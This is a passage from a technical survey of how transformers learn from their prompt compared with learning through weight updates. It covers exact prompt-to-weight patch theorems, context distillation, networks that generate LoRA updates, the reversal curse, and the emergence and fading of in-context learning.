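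A fast-weight layer must correct its errors because new pairs interfere with old ones in a matrix of fixed size, but softmax attention has less reason to do so because it keeps every pair separately. Sun and colleagues prove that softmax attention also fits into their framework, as a learner that stores all its examples and averages them, weighted by similarity, without taking gradient steps. The gap in recall also suggests that transformers don't use their context mainly by fitting a small linear model to it. If they did, layers that fit such a model explicitly should not fall so far behind them in retrieving facts. Transformers could still do both, with some heads retrieving facts and groups of layers fitting a model step by step.

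Even DeltaNet's inner loss may differ from the error on the task in the prompt. In a few-shot translation prompt, for example, the design doesn't ensure that "otter" becomes a key and "loutre" its value. The model might learn the task through its built-in gradient steps, or it might use those steps for storage while other layers recognise the task. Researchers could investigate this with the same kinds of experiment they have used on ordinary language models.

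## Context rewritten as a change of weights, 2024–2026

The weights of an ordinary transformer stay fixed while it reads a prompt, unlike the matrices in fast-weight layers. For the MLP that follows each attention layer, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for a weight change that would have had the same effect as the prompt. The formula covers softmax attention and prompts of any kind, whereas Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax to rewrite attention as a weight update. It does not establish whether the model does anything like making this change or only behaves as if it had.

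### A patch for one token

Suppose a weight of 3 multiplies an input of 2, and the prompt raises the input to 4. The product rises from 6 to 12, as it would if the input had stayed at 2 and the weight had risen to 6. The theorem applies the same idea to matrices.

Let $a$ be the attention output at the current token when the model reads that token without the prompt. The prompt changes this output to $a + d$. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, so it computes $Wa$ without the prompt and $W(a + d)$ with it. A patch $\Delta W$ has the same effect as the prompt if

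$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + d), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Delta W\,a = W d$$

Provided that $a$ is not zero, one outer product is enough:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta W\,a = W d\,\frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = W d$$

The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as it would with the prompt, so its output is also the same.

For example, let $W$ be the 2 by 2 identity matrix and $a = (1, 0)$, and suppose the prompt moves $a$ to $(1, 2)$. The shift is $d = (0, 2)$, and the patch is

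$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$, as required. But the patch has no effect on another token with $a = (0, 1)$, because its only non-zero entry multiplies the first entry of $a$. If the prompt moves this token to $(0, 3)$, it needs a different patch, with a 2 at the lower right. Each token therefore needs its own patch, including every token that the model generates.

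Other patches would work even for a single token. Adding a 5 at the lower right of the first patch doesn't change the output for $(1, 0)$, although it would turn $(0, 1)$ into $(0, 6)$. Dherin and colleagues choose the patch with the smallest sum of squared entries, which they prove is unique and has no effect on inputs at right angles to $a$. This choice is a sensible convention, but the model doesn't determine it.

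In a real transformer, the residual connection also carries the shift $d$ past the MLP, so the researchers add $d$ to the constant term at the end of the MLP as well. They patch the layers in order, so that each receives the same input it would with the prompt. Innocenti and Achour's *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) independently extended the original result to all positions, to later layers, and to blocks that rescale their vectors before attention and before the MLP.

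### Tests on regression

Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, with two-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt. The patched model without the prompt gave the same intermediate outputs as the original model with the prompt, to within about $10^{-6}$. Since the theorem guarantees this agreement, the test checks the algebra and the code.

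A second experiment compared the patches with explicit fine-tuning. The researchers took a trained one-layer transformer and updated its MLP matrix by gradient descent on the examples, one at a time. They also calculated the patch that results from putting the same examples in the prompt. The error on new inputs fell in a similar way under both methods, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. Some alignment is expected, because a small weight change reduces an error only if it points partly along the downhill gradient. The alignment they found was higher than this explains, but they tested only one layer and a very simple task.

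They also replaced attention with a recurrent layer. With attention, the patch changed less and less as more examples arrived, but with the recurrent layer it never settled. They think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at learning in context. However, the patch depends on the prompt only through the layer's output, so the finding mainly restates that attention's output settles. Softmax attention computes a weighted average, and if the weights are spread evenly, the hundredth example changes that average by about 1%, whether or not the model has learned anything from it.

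### Gradient steps by definition

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a form of gradient descent. Let $a_i$ be the attention output after the first $i$ tokens of the prompt, with $a_0 = a$, and let $W_i$ be the matrix with the corresponding patch. Each new token changes the matrix by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = -\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,G_i, \qquad G_i = -W(a_{i+1} - a_i)\,a^\top$$

This is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ on the loss $L_i(M) = \mathrm{Tr}(G_i^\top M)$, whose gradient is $G_i$. The trace multiplies the matching entries of $G_i$ and $M$ and adds them up.

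Suppose the first token of the prompt moves $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$ and the second moves it to $(1, 2)$. If the matrix $W$ starts as the identity, its lower-left entry $m$ goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2. The two losses are $-3m$ and $m$, so the first falls as $m$ grows and the second rises. Neither has a minimum or measures an error on the examples. We construct each loss from the step it is supposed to explain.

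The same construction works for any sequence of numbers. If a thermometer shows 12, 15 and then 14 degrees, its readings also follow gradient descent on $-3m$ and then $m$. The revised version of *Learning without training* acknowledges in a remark that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient steps. The patches also exist for an untrained model with random weights and for a prompt unrelated to the task. The gradient-descent interpretation therefore has the same weakness as describing the values in linear attention as error signals.

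A squared error on the examples would be a real constraint, because each step would depend on how wrong the current matrix is. Whether the patches behave this way depends on the shift $d$, which the theorem takes as given. If the attention layer is linear and has the weights of the regression construction, $d$ is the result of a gradient step. If an induction head copies an earlier token, $d$ contains that token. The patch is exact in both cases, so the formula can't be used to tell them apart.

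At any one token, a prompt of any length reaches the MLP as a single shift of its input, so adding one outer product to the MLP's first weight matrix is enough to reproduce the prompt's effect on that matrix's output. The theorem links two ways of controlling a model that researchers had developed separately: adding a vector to the hidden state, as with function vectors, and making a rank-one change to the MLP, as ROME does to edit a stored fact.

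### Equivalent and executed computations

The original proof needs a constant term at the end of the MLP, which models such as Gemma and Llama do not have. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) found other parameters that can absorb the shift in the residual connection. These are the numbers that scale the MLP's output in Gemma, and the last matrix of the MLP in Llama and Falcon. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token, every active MLP needs a patch.

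In a test on Gemma 3, the prompt requested a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same tokens without the prompt as the original did with it. In 16-bit arithmetic, agreement fell to 87.5% of tokens because the Gemma patch divides by numbers that can be very small. A more stable version of the patch restored full agreement. The method also worked for prompts containing images and for Falcon.

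These tests show that an exact equivalence can be far from describing what the model does. To calculate the patches, Goldwaser and colleagues first have to run the model with the prompt and record its hidden vectors, so the model has already processed the prompt by then. They also have to recalculate the patches for every new token. In theory, they could put the prompt's whole effect into the last layer, but they spread it over all layers to keep each change small.

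GPT-J is an especially clear case because its attention and MLP run in parallel. The MLP does not receive the attention output of its own layer, yet a patch to the MLP can still exactly reproduce the new information that attention adds.

Goldwaser and colleagues state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues likewise use "implicit" for a computation that the hardware never performs. Evidence that a model executes an update would have to come from inside the model, such as values that contain its errors.

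### Saving the memory of linear attention

With linear attention, a single change can replace the prompt for all later tokens. The prompt affects later tokens only through the sum of its outer products, $v_j k_j^\top$, and this sum does not depend on what comes next. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, store it as an extra matrix $B$ in each attention layer:

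$$o_t = \Big(B + \sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\,q_t, \qquad B = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prompt}} v_j k_j^\top$$

The model then starts the next text with this memory instead of an empty one, so the method saves the fast weights and loads them later. This also works with feature maps and a denominator, as long as the denominator is a sum of contributions from the prompt and the new text. The model must read from left to right, since otherwise the prompt's keys and values would depend on the new text.

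The existing matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ cannot generally store the prompt in this way. They act only on tokens that are present, so if all the new token vectors were zero, the sum over them would be zero whatever the matrices contained, but the prompt's contribution would still be $B$. Chen and colleagues therefore had to add a new parameter.

In tests, the converted models matched the originals up to rounding errors. In one task, certain letters were always followed by the same symbol within a sequence, and the symbol was chosen anew for each sequence. A 12-layer model predicted these symbols with 99.95% accuracy with the prompt and 2.23% without it. After conversion, it reached 99.95% without the prompt.

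For softmax attention, the conversion is only approximate because no finite matrix reproduces the exponential exactly. Chen and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with the random features of the Performer model. Removing the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56% on average, while the converted model's scores differed from those of the original with the prompt by 9.17%. In one example, the prompt said where Bill Gates was born. The converted model continued "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, while the original without the prompt continued it with the name of a cryptocurrency exchange.

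| Method | What changes | Valid for | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dherin and colleagues | first MLP matrix and final constant of each layer | one token | yes |
| Goldwaser and colleagues | MLP matrices or output scales | one token | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, linear attention | an added matrix $B$, and a term in any denominator | all later tokens | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, softmax attention | the same additions | all later tokens | no |

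### One patch for many tokens

To replace a prompt permanently in an ordinary transformer, we need one patch that works for many tokens. Suppose the prompt adds $(0, 2)$ to three different attention outputs, and $W$ is again the identity. We could add the patches for the first two, or choose the patch with the smallest total squared error over all three. The table gives the resulting shift in the second entry, which should always be 2:

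| Attention output without the prompt | Sum of the first two patches | Least-squares patch | Constant vector $(0, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 | 2.67 | 2 |

Adding a constant vector shifts every input equally, which multiplying by a matrix cannot do. In general, the shift caused by the context depends on the token, and neither a matrix nor a constant vector will reproduce it exactly.

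Dherin and colleagues fitted a least-squares patch for a one-layer regression model, using between 1 and 100 inputs. A patch fitted to few inputs worked well only on those inputs, but with more inputs, its error on new ones approached its error on the fitted ones.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extended this to Gemma 3 with a billion parameters. For each layer, they ran the model on a set of completions with and without the instruction, then fitted both a constant vector and a matrix to the differences. The best constant vector in the least-squares sense is simply the average difference, which helps to explain why researchers who steer models by adding average differences have had success with it. The patched model, without the instruction, had the following accuracies, in percent:

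| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| 8 invented facts | 100 | 99 |
| 32 invented facts | 100 | 91 |

For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to match the prompt. A patch for rewriting toxic comments removed as much toxicity as the instruction did, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions, scoring 62.2 instead of 68.1. The large loss on capitals shows that a patch can fail even when the instruction calls for facts the model has already learned. For the invented facts, accuracy also fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from those used to fit the patch, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Putting the facts in the prompt does not require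 anticipating the form of the question in the same way.

### Training a model to do without its prompt

Context distillation uses explicit gradient descent instead of a formula. A copy of the model learns to give the same answers without the prompt as the original gives with it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \Vert\ p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

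Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer from the original model. The original weights are $\theta$, the new ones are $\theta_c$, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The copy learns only the parts of the prompt that the questions draw on. Another language model usually generates these questions.

This makes distillation slow. On SQuAD, distillation with 20 generated questions per passage reached 51% of the score the model got with the passage in its prompt. With 100 questions it reached 65%, but took more than ten minutes per passage. Charakorn and colleagues expect hundreds or thousands of questions to raise the score much further.

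In ordinary context distillation, the copy learns to imitate answers written by the prompted model. In the on-policy version, the copy writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the prompted model assigns to them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the on-policy version gave higher accuracy in most settings, and that the trained copy could surpass the prompted model.

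*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) later found a limit to this advantage. It grouped problems by how often the model solved them before training. On-policy distillation was more effective than ordinary distillation when this initial accuracy was above 60%, but much less effective on harder problems, likely because a model that rarely solves a problem seldom writes an answer worth reinforcing.

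### Networks that write weight updates

Another way to avoid the slow training is to have a second network predict its result. This network reads the prompt and outputs a change to the language model's weights. The method resembles Schmidhuber's 1991 design, in which a slow network writes the weights of a fast one, except that here the fast network is a pretrained language model. The update is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is the product of two thin matrices and therefore a sum of outer products, like the contents of a fast-weight memory.

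Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI, has 309 million parameters and writes updates for Gemma 2 with 2 billion. It reads the hidden vectors that the frozen model forms for a document and outputs a change of rank 8 for one MLP matrix in every layer. A rank of one would be enough for a single token, but this update has to serve any question about the document. Longer documents get several such changes, one for each chunk of text. Charakorn and colleagues trained the network with the distillation objective on many documents, and compared it with distillation on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several passages:

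| Method | Score relative to having the text in the prompt | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 seconds |
| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |

Doc-to-LoRA is fast, but it scores lower than the model does with the text in the prompt, reaching 82.5% of that score on SQuAD and about 86% on 2WikiMultihopQA. It stored a four-digit number hidden in filler text almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the model's own context window was only 8,000. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the network learns a biased form of distillation, in which the updated model treats every question as if it were about the document.

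*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a similar objective but generates the changes for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer separately. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters. They first trained most of their network on small language models, then adapted its input and output layers to the large one. With the update and only a three-word instruction, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, compared with 63.4% without the update. It received the correct preceding tokens for each prediction. This measures how well the update stores a document's wording, not how well the model can answer questions about it.

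Cohen and Shapira (2026), in *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, trained a network on thousands of tasks, each paired with the LoRA update that gradient descent had found for it. Given a one-paragraph description of a new task, the network produces an update for Qwen3.5-2B in a few seconds. The updated model scored higher on 59 of 75 benchmarks, and lower on 8, than the original model with the same description in its prompt. The largest gain was in identifying which of two sentences contradicts common sense, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 91.1%. Some of the benchmarks came from datasets that had also supplied training tasks, though the researchers had removed the test items.

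A description is a fairly weak prompt, however. When the prompt instead contained 47 to 84 worked examples, the original model made up most or all of the difference on the multiple-choice tests OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and both parts of ARC. The update also lowered scores on two tests of factual questions, on TruthfulQA, and on extracting names in a fixed format. Cohen and Shapira think their updates work mainly by correcting the model's habits, such as preferring one answer option or writing too much. This would explain why the updates help with choosing among options but not with recalling facts.

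## Learning from the prompt compared with learning by training, 2022–2026

A weight update can change a model's next answer in the same way as a prompt but store the information in a different form. The difference shows when a question reverses the relation stated in the text. Someone who has read that a person directed a film can answer both "Who directed this film?" and "What did this person direct?" If reading a text were equivalent to taking gradient steps on it, a language model should do equally well on both questions whether the text is in its prompt or its training data.

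### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on statements that link invented people to descriptions, such as the director of a fictional film. In one run, a model with 350 million parameters trained on statements that put the description first. It then gave the right name for 99.9% of the descriptions, but never the right description for a name. When the prompt contained the statement and three solved examples of a reversal, models of four sizes reversed it in 96.67 to 100% of cases. However, the prompted models had an easier task because they handled only one new fact at a time.

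Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by putting the entire training set in the prompt. For the largest datasets they used a random eighth of the documents, because very long prompts impaired the model's performance. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored it by which of several answers it assigned the highest probability. Most of the material used nonsense words, so that knowledge from pretraining could not help. For example, from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp.

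| Training material | What the test requires | After fine-tuning | With the material in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 statements about fictional celebrities | naming the person from the description | near 0% | near 100% |
| 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | reversing a comparison | weaker | somewhat better |
| 69 pairs of premises | drawing the conclusion | above chance | much better |
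| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | reversals and deductions | above chance on reversals | moderately better |

The first result is below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had been answers during training, whatever the description, so its failure was partly a bias towards familiar answers. Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the articles, probably because the model could use related statements to work them out. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can guess that eagles are birds. When the articles contained only one fact about a category, the prompt had hardly any advantage either.

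Lampinen and colleagues also had the model draw inferences from the data in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on both the data and the inferences. This often worked better than putting the data in the prompt. The model's weights can therefore store the reversed facts, but ordinary training on the original statements does not put them there.

In a follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to think before answering, without changing the training data. They first fine-tuned the model on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to correct answers. On syllogisms, the model did almost as well as it did with the whole dataset in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of facts on which the model had not been trained to reason, while adding inferences to the training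 data for the first set did not help with the second. Plausibly, when the model writes down a fact stored in its weights, the fact enters the context, where the model can combine it with others.

Reasoning helped much less with reversals that offered no indirect route to the answer. The model could only generate candidate names and check whether it could recall the right description for each, and its checks were unreliable. It did better than without reasoning but much worse than the prompted model.

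### Why a gradient step stores one direction

The outer products in a gradient step explain the asymmetry. Let the vector $(1, 0)$ stand for a name and $(0, 1)$ for a description. A linear model that starts at zero and learns to predict the description from the name receives the update

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

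Multiplying this matrix by the name returns the description, but multiplying it by the description returns zero. The reverse association would need the transposed matrix, which training never produces because the model never had to predict the name from the description and so never made an error there. A real language model is far more complicated, but its training on text is one-sided in the same way.

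Attention can avoid the problem. When a sentence begins with the name, earlier layers can copy information about the name into the later tokens of the description. A question about the description then matches these tokens and retrieves the name. A fast-weight memory could do this too, if its slow weights learned to write the name under the description. Reversal in context is thus strong evidence that reading a text differs from fine-tuning on it, as Shen and colleagues had argued against Dai and colleagues. It is not evidence against fast weights, or against gradient descent on an inner loss that treats the description as the input and the name as the target.

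### Where fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning has the advantage when there are many examples and the test resembles them. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages whose strings follow a random grammar. They tested whether a model gives valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

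Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods had the same number of strings, although Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well with in-context learning. When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules for the test, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

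They also compared which strings were hard to predict with each method. The two rankings were fairly similar after a few examples and less so after many, which should not happen if the methods are equivalent algorithms. Going through the strings repeatedly improved the results of fine-tuning, but repeating them in the prompt made the results worse, probably because the repeats took up space that new strings could have used.

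Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting conclusions of earlier comparisons to the design of the experiments. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave it more examples or a larger model, while some that favoured the prompt stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes. Prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples also have an advantage. In a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, the prompted model kept its general command of language, while the fine-tuned model lost part of it. On MNLI, a set of natural-language inferences, fine-tuning generalised better to unfamiliar data, so the tie between the two methods on artificial languages does not hold everywhere.

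If a prompt does worse than fine-tuning on the same data, the model may have failed to keep the information or failed to use it. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint from the company Hassana Labs, separate the two with a formula for the average number of bits that new data saves when the model predicts held-out text:

$$\text{saving} = \text{information stored} + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}$$

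Prior repair is the benefit of better general expectations, for example about the format of the answers. Decoding loss is the loss from using stored information poorly. A transformer's cache of keys and values loses none of the text as long as it fits in the context window, so any advantage of fine-tuning must come from decoding. Decoding loss was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and may be much lower in current models.

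### Rules and similar examples

When examples share features, copying from similar ones and repeatedly correcting errors can lead to different answers. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference in a simple test, where each item has two features, the first A or B and the second X or W. AX and AW are labelled "star", and BW is labelled "circle". The model must label BX, which it has not encountered. The simplest rule is that only the first feature matters, so BX is a circle. Going by similarity gives a tie, because BX shares one feature with a star (AX) and one with a circle (BW).

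Small transformers that had learned the items during training always followed the rule, while those that received the items in their context chose star and circle equally often.

Gradient descent can produce both patterns. Let star be +1 and circle −1, and give a linear model one weight for each feature, all starting at zero:

| Procedure | A | B | X | W | Score for BX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
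| One gradient step (learning rate 1, summed over the items) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Many small steps, until convergence | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A single training step produces the tie, whereas continued training produces the rule, so the in-context behaviour resembles a single step, or plain copying, more than it resembles continued training. The match is only rough. BW appeared twice as often as the other items in the main experiment, which should have tipped a single step towards "circle", but the transformers' answers stayed even.

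Pretrained language models behaved differently when Chan and colleagues gave them the same puzzle, with colours and shapes as features and nonsense words as labels. The answers of a model with 70 billion parameters shifted towards the feature that predicted the label, although not completely, while those of a model with 1 billion parameters hardly shifted. Small transformers also followed the rule in context after training on data that required it. Large language models therefore do something beyond one-step copying. Either repeated error correction or a learned preference for simple rules would explain this.

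### Training data that favours the context

A transformer can learn from its prompt only if training has given it this ability, and some training data fails to produce it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight images with their labels, followed by a new image. The labels never changed during training, so the model could either store them in its weights or use the label of a similar image in the prompt.

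Two tests distinguished learning labels from the prompt from recalling labels stored during training. In the first, the prompt assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random to two unfamiliar characters, which made stored labels useless. In the second, the character to be labelled did not appear among the prompt's examples, so only stored labels could help.

Learning from the context required bursty data, in which a character that appears in a prompt tends to appear there several times. It also required a large number of characters, each of them rare. Going from 100 to 1,600 characters improved learning from the context and weakened storage in the weights. Giving each character several possible labels, or more varied handwriting, had a similar effect. All of these properties make stored answers harder to acquire or less reliable, while the prompt still supplies the answer.

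At first no model could both recall characters from training and learn new ones from the context. Both abilities appeared together when some characters were much more common than others, following Zipf's law. Under this law, the frequency of the character at rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. With 12,800 characters and $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common make up about 29% of all images, while the rarest appears about once in 128,000. The model stored the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, which may help explain why language models have both abilities.

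Recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never learned from the context in this experiment, but LSTMs did learn from context on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued the same kind of training for up to 100 times as many steps. The models' ability to learn from the context appeared, peaked and then faded as they gradually came to rely on answers stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. The fading was surprising because every training prompt contained examples of the right character, so the models could have solved the task from the context alone.

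Deeper models lost the ability to learn from the prompt about as quickly as shallower ones. The ability lasted longer when the training data had more characters, and a moderately skewed distribution delayed both its appearance and its decline. Penalising large weights during training seemed to prevent the loss. The ability also faded when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA models, but they did not train a language model on text.

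Part of the explanation is that rare items do not stay rare. Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a model that chooses between a stored answer and one copied from the context, depending on which is more accurate. If the model has come across an item $n$ times and there are $C$ possible labels, the avoidable part of the stored answer's loss is roughly

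$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

With ten labels this is 0.21 after 100 encounters and 0.03 after 1,000. Copying does not improve in this way, because irrelevant labels in the prompt always add some error, so stored answers eventually become more accurate. Fine-tuning a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, to memorise certain data weakened its ability to learn from the context. The theory does not explain why this ability also fades when both strategies could be equally accurate, as in the 2023 experiments.

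Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined this case in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The strategy that replaced in-context learning still depended partly on the prompt. The model had stored which label belongs to which character, but it could give that label only if it also appeared somewhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong image. The second layer found a label in the prompt and copied it, in almost the same way before and after the change. The heads in the first layer stopped passing on information about the previous token and attended to the current token instead. Because both strategies use the second layer, the slow development of the later strategy helped in-context learning to appear early. In-context learning did not fade when the image to be labelled was an exact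 copy of one in the prompt.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, November 2026) shows that fading does not require separate circuits. The paper returns to the regression problems of Raventós and colleagues, where a model trained on a limited set of tasks can either average over those tasks or solve new ones. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, which has fixed features and therefore cannot develop circuits. As the training data grew, kernel regression first learned the average of the training tasks, then solved new tasks well, and finally returned to the tasks it had been trained on.

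The proposed explanation is that the general solution is a simplified version of the memorising one. Kernel methods learn simple polynomials before complicated ones, and the general solution is roughly what they have learned by degree three. One gradient step from zero predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_*)$, which is a sum of products of three numbers from the prompt and therefore has degree three. In this setting, one could say that learning in context by a gradient step is what a model does before it has finished memorising its training tasks.

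Transformers behaved in line with this account. When Turnbull and Simon removed the finer statistical detail from a fixed number of training tasks, memorisation came much later. The number of tasks therefore matters less than how closely they resemble a normal distribution. Gibson and colleagues did find competing circuits in their transformers and could shift the balance between them, so competition is one of the ways the ability can fade.

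### Facts stored in the MLPs

Much of what a language model retains from training seems to be in its MLPs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, cite work from 2021 and 2022 that describes these layers as collections of keys and values. The formula for the MLP suggests this description. If $u_r$ is row $r$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w_r$ is column $r$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, then

$$W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}h) = \sum_r w_r\, g(u_r^\top h)$$

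Each hidden unit in an MLP compares the input with a key $u_r$ and adds a value $w_r$ to the extent that they match. But language models store far more facts than their MLPs could if each unit held only one.

Garcia and colleagues therefore spread every fact over all the units. To store the value $v_i$ (say, the vector for "Paris") under the key $k_i$ ("France"), they choose two random matrices $A$ and $G$ and calculate the rest of the MLP without any training:

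$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix $B$ has the same form as the memory of a linear transformer, a sum of outer products with a feature map, but $B$ becomes part of the slow weights.

The feature map reduces interference because the dot product of two feature vectors is approximately proportional to the square of the dot product of the keys. In the earlier example of a memory that holds 5 under $(1, 0)$ and 7 under $(0.6, 0.8)$, reading the first key returned 9.2. Squaring the dot product exactly would give $5 + 7 \times 0.36 = 7.52$, and the error shrinks quickly as the keys overlap less.

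For $F$ facts, the construction needs a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$, which is the best possible growth rate. An earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters for the same number of facts. Inside a transformer, the MLP must also score the right answer clearly above all others, because attention has to find the key in a sentence such as "What is the capital of France?" and delivers only an imprecise copy of it. The constructed MLPs met this condition inside small transformers. Garcia and colleagues could also edit facts by swapping in a new MLP. This worked almost perfectly when they changed 10% of the facts, whereas the score of earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30%.

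They also prove that any MLP of this form, trained or constructed, can be written as such a memory for its own inputs and outputs, as long as a certain matrix is invertible:

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \Big(\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Big)\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$$

This has the same structure as the mesa-layer without decay or penalty. Both are sums of outer products, with an inverse that corrects for overlaps between the keys. But the theorem applies whatever the MLP computes, so it cannot show that a language model stores its facts in this way. The construction shows that an MLP can be a very efficient memory, much as the regression construction showed that attention can take a gradient step.

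### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A prompt can conflict with what a model learned in training. Singh and colleagues tested this in a two-layer transformer by swapping the labels of two familiar characters in the prompt. A model that relies on the prompt should give the new label, and one that relies on its weights should give the old one. Early in training, the model relied on the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it used both strategies, shifting from the prompt toward its weights. By the end of training, it gave the old label every time.

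Wei and colleagues found that large language models follow flipped labels in the prompt more readily than small ones. Turnbull and Simon point out, however, that a model given false information in the prompt should ideally rely on what it has memorised.

The structure of the transformer suggests how it resolves conflicts between the prompt and stored facts. Attention and the MLPs add their outputs to the same vector. If attention raises the score of the prompt's answer by 4 and an MLP raises that of the stored answer by 3, a softmax over these two answers gives them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. These probabilities could change if the prompt repeated its claim or if the stored fact had appeared more often in training. In practice the contributions are not independent, because later MLPs also receive attention's output as input.

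### How far the comparison with two memories holds

The distinction between fast and slow memory correctly describes how long information lasts. A model retains what it reads only while the text is in its prompt, unless someone trains the model on that text or converts the prompt into a weight change. Chan and colleagues compare the fast memory to the brain's hippocampus, which stores recent experience, and the slow memory to its neocortex, which learns gradually. But the brain also transfers memories from one to the other, and an ordinary transformer has no such process.

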